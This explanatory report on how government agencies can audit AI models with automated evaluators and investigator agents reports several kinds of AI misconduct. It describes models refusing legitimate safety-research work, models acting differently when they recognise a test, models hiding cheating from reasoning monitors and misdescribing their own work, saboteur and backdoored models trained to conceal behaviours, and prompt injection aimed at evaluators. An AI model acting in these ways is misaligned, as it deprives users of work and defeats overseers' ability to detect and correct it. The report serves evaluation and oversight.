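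The reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. Without it, they had often mistaken a legitimately found flag for a trick, because flags can be hidden in many places. They had also struggled to tell from the transcript whether the target model had succeeded.

CAISI then took its coding tests fully offline and limited internet access in its hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved websites. It also rewrote its test instructions, some of which had been vague or too strict. CVE-Bench's instructions, for example, had left out the requirement to use the specified flaw. Clearer rules also reduced the reviewer's false alarms, because it is hard to judge whether a model broke an unwritten rule.

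### How an investigator agent works

A scanner can find a behaviour only if it occurred during a test, so investigator agents try to make it occur. The best-known example is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. It said it did this to make the tool independent of any AI company.

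Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing AI models, uses three models: the target, an investigator that runs the conversation with it, and a judge that scores the conversation. One of Anthropic's first experiments with Petri tested whether models would report their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked.

1. A researcher writes down a hypothesis as a short paragraph in plain English. This "seed" might describe an AI assistant at a company that is secretly breaking the law.
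2. The investigator plans the scenario. It invents the company, writes the target's standing instructions and makes up the documents and tools.
3. The investigator gives the target a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, with the evidence of wrongdoing deep inside them. When the target calls a tool, the investigator writes a fake result.
4. The investigator reads each response and decides what to do next. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the investigator can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
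5. The judge scores the transcript and cites the messages behind each score, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

The current version has over 170 seeds and scores 38 kinds of behaviour from 1 to 10, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Each conversation can last up to 30 turns, and a full run typically takes a few hours. A related tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, generates seeds from a description of a behaviour, which suits an agency that wants to study one behaviour in depth.

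In the whistleblowing experiment, models reported wrongdoing more often when the company's leaders were complicit and when the models' instructions gave them more freedom to act. Some tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

Petri can also run the same tests on many models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds twice on each target, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the investigator and once with GPT-5.1. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. In the transcripts, it often did something nobody had asked for and then misdescribed it when questioned. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing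 models, because the absolute numbers depend on which seeds the researchers wrote.

UK AISI has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulation of Anthropic's internal work. The standard version of Petri often generated suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the team built a closer imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the work would change the target model, and whether a user was present.

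The judge flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. People read some of the flagged cases, and all the ones they read were false alarms, usually because the target had a reasonable explanation for doing something in a less than ideal way. Souly and colleagues concluded that they had found no sabotage, though a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. They also had trouble improving the judge because they had no confirmed cases to learn from.

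Because the investigator had instructions to look for misbehaviour, it sometimes turned a harmless task into a troubling one. In one case, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about doing pupils' homework for them, and models sometimes refused the new task. If an agency counted those refusals, its results would partly reflect the investigator's changes to the task.

### AuditBench

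Researchers need models with known problems to measure how often an investigator agent finds a real one. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

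They made four versions for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves that way. In each pair, one version had weaker training in concealment, and the other had stronger training that also penalised confessions. Before the concealment training, the models that had learned from documents confessed on over half of the test prompts. Anthropic reported that the stronger training reduced confessions to under 2%.

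The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write about 25,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) before it had to submit ten guesses. Another model then decided whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this investigation 16 times for each combination of target and tool set.

| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of text for the target to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
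| Batches of prompts for the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies with the first words already filled in | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely between target models. The average across tools was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% on those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On this hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. An agency doesn't know which group a new frontier model would resemble, so it can't assume the 58% figure applies.

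Petri scored low partly because its standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. It still helped with some behaviours, such as giving in to users' mistakes, where the investigator found the models in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. But the investigator found the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it.

A real audit would be harder in two ways. Haiku had ten guesses, but an agency needs to know which guess is right before it can act. Every model in AuditBench also had a problem to find, so the results don't show how often an investigator would report a problem in a model that has none.

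### Why good tools don't always help

Some tools produced clear evidence of a hidden behaviour, yet the investigator still failed to identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator never used the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs where the tool took one prompt at a time. The batch version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, did much better, mainly because the investigator didn't have to write the prompts itself.

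Other tools distracted the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri. The honesty tool led models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those.

The investigator could also misread the right evidence. One target cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool for reading the target's activations pointed to competitive programming and the format of test inputs and outputs, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A tool's success in a laboratory demonstration is therefore weak evidence that it will improve an agency's audit. The agency has to test the whole system, including the agent that will use the tool.

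Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new, and much stronger models are now available. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. But stronger investigators can still make mistakes. In the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that people overlooked for some time.

An experiment on a stronger model shows how much a human reviewer can add to automated testing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results, and identified all five correctly.

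The automated system exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them into average scores and an overall report. The harmless versions also behaved oddly at times, which made the averages look similar. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An agency should therefore have its staff read the worst cases, even when the summary looks reassuring.

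These saboteur models had not been trained to hide from an audit, so the test was fairly easy. Even so, the researcher missed a striking clue when one model, given the words "The next time I'm deployed," continued with a plan to put vulnerabilities and backdoors into Anthropic's systems. Prompting a model this way resembles text completion, the method that worked best in AuditBench.

### What agencies can use these tools for

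Government agencies have the strongest case for using these tools to check their own tests. Before publishing a score, an agency can use AI to scan every transcript for refusals, broken tools and known forms of cheating, then have people confirm the findings. AISI and CAISI have both found errors this way that would have changed what they could say about a model. Where cheating is common, CAISI suggests building an AI judge into the scoring system to automatically fail attempts that break the rules.

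Investigator agents are good at producing leads. If a transcript shows a model disabling a safety monitor, and staff confirm that the record is genuine and the scenario fair, the agency has evidence it can act on, regardless of the investigator's average success rate. A report that finds no problems is much less useful. In AuditBench, an investigator that could only chat with the model missed almost two thirds of the hidden behaviours, even though it had been told there was one to find.

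Agencies also need to make sure that the evaluator will do the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help AISI staff format text for their sabotage study because the research involved deception. On another project, it agreed only after a researcher wrote a document explaining why the work mattered, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused even then. If an agency depends on one company's model, that model might refuse to read the most important transcripts.

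Specialists still have to decide what counts as a dangerous result. Dubois and colleagues note that technical subjects often need expert labellers, and a scanner checked only against the labels of non-experts may learn their mistakes. In hacking tests, someone who understands the security flaw has to judge whether a model exploited it or found a way around it.

Biology needs specialists even more, because transcripts don't contain all the evidence. A scanner can check whether a model gave detailed instructions for growing a virus, but researchers need a laboratory study to find out whether those instructions would help a person with little training. In such a study, participants work with a safe substitute for the virus, and only some of them can use the model. Biologists have to design the study, supervise it and judge the results.

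## Measuring the AI evaluator's errors and deciding what people must check

An agency that uses an AI evaluator to read transcripts needs to know how often the evaluator is wrong and in which direction. The direction matters because a false alarm wastes staff time, while a missed violation can let a dangerous model reach the market unnoticed.

### The basic error rates

Four numbers describe how well an evaluator sorts transcripts:

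- The detection rate is the number of violations the evaluator flags, divided by the number of violations there are. Statisticians call it sensitivity.
- The false alarm rate is the number of harmless transcripts the evaluator flags, divided by the number of harmless transcripts. One minus this rate is the specificity.
- Prevalence is the number of violations divided by the number of transcripts.
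- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: the violations flagged, divided by all flags.

Precision depends on the other three:

precision = (detection rate × prevalence) / (detection rate × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The prevalence of violations matters more than people tend to expect. In an invented example, an agency has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 contain real violations. Its evaluator detects 90% of the transcripts with violations and wrongly flags 1% of those without.

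| | Real violations | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8.3% of the flags are correct, because there are so many harmless transcripts that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the violations. The evaluator is still very useful because it greatly reduces how much people must read. At ten minutes per transcript, reading all the transcripts would take about 166,700 hours, or roughly 95 working years, while reading only the flagged ones would take 1,815 hours, or about one working year.

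The same evaluator would look far better in a typical validation test. If 500 of 1,000 test transcripts contained violations, it would flag 450 of those 500 and only 5 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. Its F1 score, the measure on which the refusal scanner reached 0.998, would be 0.94, compared with 0.15 on the million transcripts. An agency should therefore ask for the detection and false alarm rates separately and use them to calculate precision at the prevalence it expects.

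A second AI reviewer can further reduce the number of transcripts people must read. Suppose it rereads the 10,890 flagged transcripts with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and its mistakes are independent of the first evaluator's. It would keep about 1,355 flagged transcripts, which people could read in 226 hours, and 855 of them (63%) would contain real violations. But it would also discard 45 real violations, raising the number missed from 100 to 145. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since language models often make the same mistakes.

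If the evaluator gives a confidence score, an agency can also change the score at which it flags a transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest setting this threshold according to how many false alarms the user can tolerate. Suppose a lower threshold raised the detection rate to 97% and the false alarm rate to 5%. The evaluator would catch 70 more violations, but it would flag 50,920 transcripts in total, and staff would spend about 95 extra hours for each additional violation caught. That may be worth it for an attempt to disable a safety monitor, but probably not for a guessed answer in a hacking test.

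### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Sometimes an agency wants a rate, for example to compare two models. The raw share of flagged transcripts is a poor estimate of that rate. In the example, the flagged share is 1.089%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening in 1978. Some flags are real violations and the rest are false alarms, so:

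flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives their formula:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is the correct 0.1%.

When violations are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can make the formula's estimate badly wrong. If the agency believed the rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, it would estimate about 2,120 violations instead of 1,000. If it believed the rate was 1.1%, its estimate would be negative. People would have to label about 38,000 harmless transcripts to measure the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

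Reading every flag avoids this difficulty. The agency then knows that 900 flags are real, and dividing 900 by the detection rate of 0.9 gives 1,000 violations. It no longer needs the false alarm rate, but it does need a reliable detection rate, which is harder to get.

For common behaviours, such as refusals, the agency can use prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The AI evaluator labels every transcript, and people label a small random sample. The agency compares the two sets of labels on that sample to estimate how far the evaluator's rate is off, then corrects the evaluator's overall rate by that amount.

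Suppose the evaluator flags 6% of 20,000 transcripts as refusals. People label 500 of them and find 25 refusals. The evaluator flagged 28 of the same 500, including 24 of the 25 real refusals, so its rate on this sample was 0.6 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from 6% gives a corrected estimate of 5.4%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points. The human labels alone would have given 5%, with a margin of 1.9 points. Without the evaluator, people would need to label about four times as many transcripts for the same precision.

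The gain depends on the evaluator and the people rarely disagreeing. If they disagreed often, the correction would itself be uncertain, and the AI labels would add little. The method also treats the human labels as correct and needs enough violations in the sample. With one violation per 1,000 transcripts, a sample of 500 would usually contain none.

### Why misses are hard to measure

Staff can find false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, but missed violations are scattered among the unflagged ones, which staff would not normally read. In the example, 100 violations remain among 989,110 unflagged transcripts, or about one in 9,900.

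If staff read 3,000 of these transcripts at random, which would take 500 hours, they would have only about a 26% chance of finding a missed violation. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no violations, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. For 3,000 transcripts that is 0.1%, or nearly 1,000 missed violations in the full set. An agency with 900 confirmed violations and a clean sample could therefore have an evaluator that catches anywhere from fewer than half of violations to all of them.

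To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, staff would have to read about 29,600 unflagged transcripts, which would take more than twice as long as reading all the flagged ones.

The Heron example has the same problem on a smaller scale. The estimate of about 80 missed violations was based on only two found in a sample of 500, so the true total could plausibly be from about 10 to 280.

Agencies can find more misses by choosing which transcripts to read. When a behaviour is rare, Dubois and colleagues recommend running a broader scanner first, then reading what it picks out. Suppose this scanner picked out 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts, and these contained 80 of the 100 misses. A random sample of 3,000 from the 20,000 would contain 12 misses on average, enough for a rough estimate. Staff would still have to sample the remaining transcripts, because they would include any violation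 that neither scanner recognises.

### Planting known violations

Staff can measure the detection rate with much less work by using violations the agency already knows about. They mix these, unmarked, into the other transcripts, run the evaluator as usual, and count how many of them it flags. If it flags 270 of 300 planted violations, its detection rate on them is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. Staff would have to make or collect the 300 cases, but they wouldn't have to search tens of thousands of harmless transcripts.

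Dubois and colleagues recommend synthetic examples when real ones are rare, and point to a tool from the research organisation RAND. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists weaknesses that earlier research found in AI judges. For instance, small changes in a judge's instructions can change its verdict, and judges may be biased towards long answers or their own output.

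US agencies have also endorsed the general idea of testing the systems that watch AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency), sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices include validating monitors and running drills that cover detection.

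Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, because someone who writes a violation for a test will probably write a clear one. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners are more promising on explicit signs of cheating than on subtle ones. In AuditBench, the investigator's success rate differed by more than a factor of two depending on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviours into the models.

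A gap like this could badly mislead an agency. If the evaluator caught 90% of the planted violations but only 60% of the real ones, an agency that confirmed 900 real violations would estimate from the 90% rate that the evaluator had missed 100, when it had missed 600. The agency couldn't discover this error by reviewing only the flagged transcripts.

The best planted cases are probably real violations from earlier tests, with names and other details changed. But these are also biased, because they include only violations that someone caught. An agency could ask a separate team to write subtler versions, then check whether experienced reviewers can tell the planted transcripts from real ones. If the reviewers can, the evaluator might be able to as well.

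The agency should also report the detection rate for each kind of violation. If ten kinds are equally common and an evaluator catches every violation of nine kinds but none of the tenth, its average detection rate is 90%, yet it would always pass a model whose only violations are of the tenth kind.

### UK AISI's framework for AI judges

Error rates show how often an evaluator is wrong, but not why. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, published in July 2025, introduced a statistical framework for finding patterns in the mistakes while the evaluator does its normal work. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the full version in *Skewed Score*.

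Their running example is a researcher called Florence, who has graded 100 of a model's answers from 1 to 10 and wants an AI judge to take over. She has the judge grade the same answers. The framework assumes that each grade reflects a score on a hidden continuous scale, which a set of cut-off points divides into ten grades. In its simplest form, the model for the hidden score is:

hidden score = β₀ + β₁ × grader

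The grader variable is +1 for the AI judge and −1 for Florence, so β₀ is the average of the two graders and 2β₁ is the gap between them. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for the gap. In the example, the whole range is below zero, which means the judge is consistently stricter than Florence. She can change the judge's instructions or allow for the difference when she reads its scores.

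She can then add other factors to the equation:

- A term for the model that wrote each answer lets Florence compare two models while she checks the judge.
- A term that combines judge and model shows whether the judge favours particular models, such as those from its own family.
- A term for length shows whether the judge rewards longer answers.
- Terms for individual questions help to separate random disagreement from a consistent bias on certain questions.

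An agency could use the same approach for yes-or-no findings. It might learn that its evaluator flags fewer violations in long transcripts or is more lenient towards one developer's models. The second bias would be especially serious because it would distort comparisons between companies even if the overall error rate were low.

Florence's data are simulated, so the example shows how to detect a bias but not how biased real judges are. The framework also measures the judge against human graders, who can be wrong. It can't make up for the shortage of violations either. If people have labelled only five real violations, they can learn very little about which ones the evaluator misses.

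### What NIST's guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents on evaluation statistics in early 2026. The first, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks that a program runs and scores. NIST announced the draft on 30 January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have issued a final version.

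NIST's draft best practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to state their uncertainty, using confidence intervals or standard errors, and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measures. The draft also notes that automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less well on subjective ones. Deciding whether a transcript shows deception is often a more subjective task.

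Other governments have started to refer to the draft. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, referred readers to it for further advice on testing agents. The network's own best-practice document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an agency can't use it to decide what error rate is acceptable.

The companion document, NIST AI 800-3, followed in February. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalised accuracy). The margin of error is larger for generalised accuracy because the benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Keller and colleagues tested their methods on results from 22 language models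 on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

They wrote about target models, but the distinction also applies to an AI evaluator. Its detection rate on 300 planted violations is like benchmark accuracy. The agency wants the equivalent of generalised accuracy, which it can calculate from the planted cases only if they resemble real ones.

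Their statistical models also separate two reasons for a middling score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives the example of two sets of problems on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the tested models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On logic problems, they more often gave different answers to the same question across attempts.

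Running an AI evaluator twice helps only if its errors vary between runs. If it has an independent 90% chance of catching each violation on each run, two runs will catch 99%. If it always catches the same nine violations out of ten and misses the tenth, a second run will find nothing new, and the agency needs a different evaluator or a person to catch the tenth.

NIST is still extending its guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in November 2026, announced a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, with comments open until 22 February. In March, NIST (2026) described validated methods for monitoring AI systems already in use as "nascent". An agency that wants to set a minimum detection rate for its AI evaluator will probably have to justify the figure itself.

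### Which cases always go to a person

Because an evaluator's average error rate can hide its worst mistakes, the rule for human review should depend on what is at stake as well as on the evaluator's confidence. A person should read a transcript if any of the following is true:

- An AI reviewer suspects something so serious that one confirmed case could change the agency's decision, such as an attack on real systems or an attempt to disable monitoring. A second AI reviewer can't clear such a case.
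- The agency intends to rely on the transcript in a decision about a developer.
- The evaluator flagged a kind of violation for which the agency has not measured its detection rate.
- The evaluator refused to read the transcript or did not finish, or part of the record is missing.
- Two AI reviewers both flagged it, even for something less serious.
- It belongs to the sample of unflagged transcripts that staff check for misses.

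For less serious matters, a second AI reviewer can dismiss a flag without human review, as long as staff regularly check some of the dismissed flags.

People can check an AI evaluator's flags faster when it cites the passages behind them, which matters because some transcripts are far too long to read in ten minutes. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes experimental AI judges that also explain how a cited source does or doesn't support a claim. But these citations and explanations don't help people find violations the evaluator missed, because it produces none for them.

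In the example of a million transcripts, staff would read the 1,355 that both AI reviewers flagged. They would read about 950 more if one in ten of the flags that the second reviewer dismissed concerned something serious. They would also read 3,000 unflagged transcripts, most of them from the suspicious group. All this reading would take about 885 hours, or half a working year for one person. More than half of that time would be spent on transcripts that the evaluator had passed as harmless.

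## Shared blind spots, gaming and models stronger than their evaluator

Planted violations show how often an evaluator errs on cases people thought to write. They reveal much less about errors the evaluator shares with the target model, or about a target that behaves differently when tested. The evaluator may also be less capable than the model it judges.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An agency might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing an evaluator from a different company than the target's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how well this works. Nine judge models marked answers by 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. The researchers then compared these marks with how similar each model was to the judge, using this measure:

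similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on at least 81% of questions, so without correcting for chance, all good models would look alike. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and higher scores mean more shared mistakes.

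Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

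The same team compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this too. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. An AI judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is evaluating will mark the wrong answer as correct.

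Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that such a panel is worth:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of errors)

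The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Simulated panels of ten people were worth four to six votes. Many of the questions were deliberately ambiguous, but the panel of judges was worth only 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

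Nobody has published the same calculation for evaluators that read transcripts. If the correlation were similar, the three reviewers in CAISI's cheating detector would be worth about 1.7 independent reviewers. An agency might also use two evaluators that each miss 10% of violations. Both would miss the same 10 violations in every 1,000 if their errors were independent, but about 45 if their errors had a correlation of 0.39.

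Judges from different companies can still share errors. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors.

Evidence that judges favour their own answers is more mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of this apparent bias is uncertainty, since a judge that can't solve a problem may prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Correcting for this removed almost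 99% of the measured bias on a mathematics test, though most models still favoured their own answers on a general knowledge test. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family.

An agency therefore has to measure shared errors on its own material. It can run several candidate evaluators on transcripts that people have labelled, then choose the ones whose mistakes overlap least. Kohli recommends caution when a panel's effective votes are fewer than half its members. Agreement between similar models is weak evidence that a transcript is harmless, so staff still need to sample unflagged transcripts even if the agency adds more evaluators.

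### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better than usual, or hides a dangerous skill by failing on purpose, even a perfect evaluator would draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate transcript.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

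The results are tentative, as peralice says, and this comparison covers a single, obviously artificial task. Across a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and the next most honest model about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. An agency that used only artificial tasks might conclude that the model had largely stopped cheating.

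Models' written reasoning sometimes mentions being tested. OpenAI published examples of a model reasoning about whether hidden tests would run on its code, or whether anyone would notice that it had used a forbidden tool. An evaluator can search for such passages, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers have begun to report on the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

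One response is to make tests more realistic, as UK AISI did when it built a close imitation of Anthropic's coding assistant for its sabotage study. Records of real use are even more realistic, but the developer holds them, and they contain few of the dangerous situations that tests create on purpose.

An agency can also repeat peralice's comparison by running each test with and without telling the model that it is a test. About 30 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a drop from 34% to 7%. Detecting a drop from 57% to 53% would take around 2,400 runs of each. A large gap shows that the agency can't rely on the test score to predict normal behaviour. But the absence of a gap is ambiguous, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

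If a model does badly on a dangerous task, the agency can check whether it is deliberately underperforming by briefly training a copy on similar tasks and testing it again. A sudden jump in the score suggests that the model already had the skill. This check requires the right to fine-tune the model, which outside evaluators often don't have.

### Text that misleads the evaluator

An evaluator has to read what the target wrote, and language models do not reliably separate their instructions from other text. A target's transcript could therefore contain planted instructions that the evaluator follows, a problem known as prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this weakness and describes a benchmark in which an agent based on GPT-4 followed instructions planted in outside material in about a quarter of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, so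 that rate is weak evidence about current evaluators.

The target may mislead the evaluator without addressing it, just by giving a false account of its own work. People can fall for this too. When peralice's automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. An agency whose staff clear flags after a quick read could discard correct findings this way.

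Style can also distort a verdict when nothing is trying to deceive the judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a model may format its refusals differently from its other answers, and that a judge may react to the format.

The best protection is to give the evaluator evidence that the target didn't write. The test software can record commands, file changes and network connections separately, and the evaluator can compare the target's account with that record. The evaluator also shouldn't be able to change records or delete flags, which limits the damage it can do if misled. Syed and colleagues warn that researchers have tested the available defences in ways that make the results hard to compare, so an agency has to try them on its own evaluator.

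An agency can detect some behaviours without an AI judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable loopholes to a well-known set of programming tasks, so that an ordinary program can check whether a model has used one, and the model's explanations cannot affect the result. The program detects only the planted loopholes, so an AI evaluator or a person still has to look for others.

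### Training that hides the evidence

Evaluators work much better when they can read a model's written reasoning. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, GPT-4o monitored a more capable model for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o detected cheating much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. Developers can destroy this advantage through training, even by accident.

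*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a case at Google. In a small training run that produced no released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the fuller account from Google's safety report. The frequency of words associated with cheating fell 61% in the reasoning, while the frequency of signs of cheating in the solutions rose 26%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions of cheating.

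If the model had cheated 100 times at the start, and the signs in its solutions track real cheating, it would have cheated 126 times at the end. An evaluator that relied on the model's reasoning could have found 89 cases at the start and 80 at the end, so it would have reported a small improvement while cheating rose by about a quarter. A keyword search would have suggested that cheating had fallen by more than half.

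*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a second case, in which researchers trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes. When the researchers added a penalty to the training, models cheated while their reasoning described honest work. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro did this better than any current model, but nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

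Google cites its result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An agency could ask every developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, directly or by accident, and request the training records that support the answer. If the answer is yes, the evaluator should give more weight to the model's actions than to its reasoning.

The same problem can affect an agency's own evaluator. A developer with a copy can train a model until the evaluator stops flagging it, but the flagged behaviour may remain. Petri is open-source, so any developer can do this with the standard version. An agency can publish its general method but keep some scenarios and at least one evaluator private. If a model does much better on the published tests than on the private ones, the developer may have trained it to pass the published ones.

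### Evaluators supplied by a regulated company

The companies that agencies want to check also make many of the best evaluator models. UK AISI has relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Hugging Face investigators used an OpenAI model to study OpenAI's agents.

No supplier is publicly known to have tampered with an agency's evaluator, but ordinary business decisions could also cause trouble. A supplier might update the model, after which the agency's measured error rates would no longer apply. It might also retire the model, raise the price or add a filter that blocks transcripts about hacking. The supplier can also learn what the agency is looking for by seeing its queries, unless the contract and the technical set-up prevent this.

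Governments can also cut off access to an evaluator model. The US ban on non-citizens using Mythos and Fable would have left any European agency that relied on Fable as its evaluator without it.

*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) argues that organisations using AI models they don't own may have a capable monitor but lack the logs and version control they need to use it well. An agency in that position can't show which version of the evaluator produced a finding, so a developer could challenge the finding.

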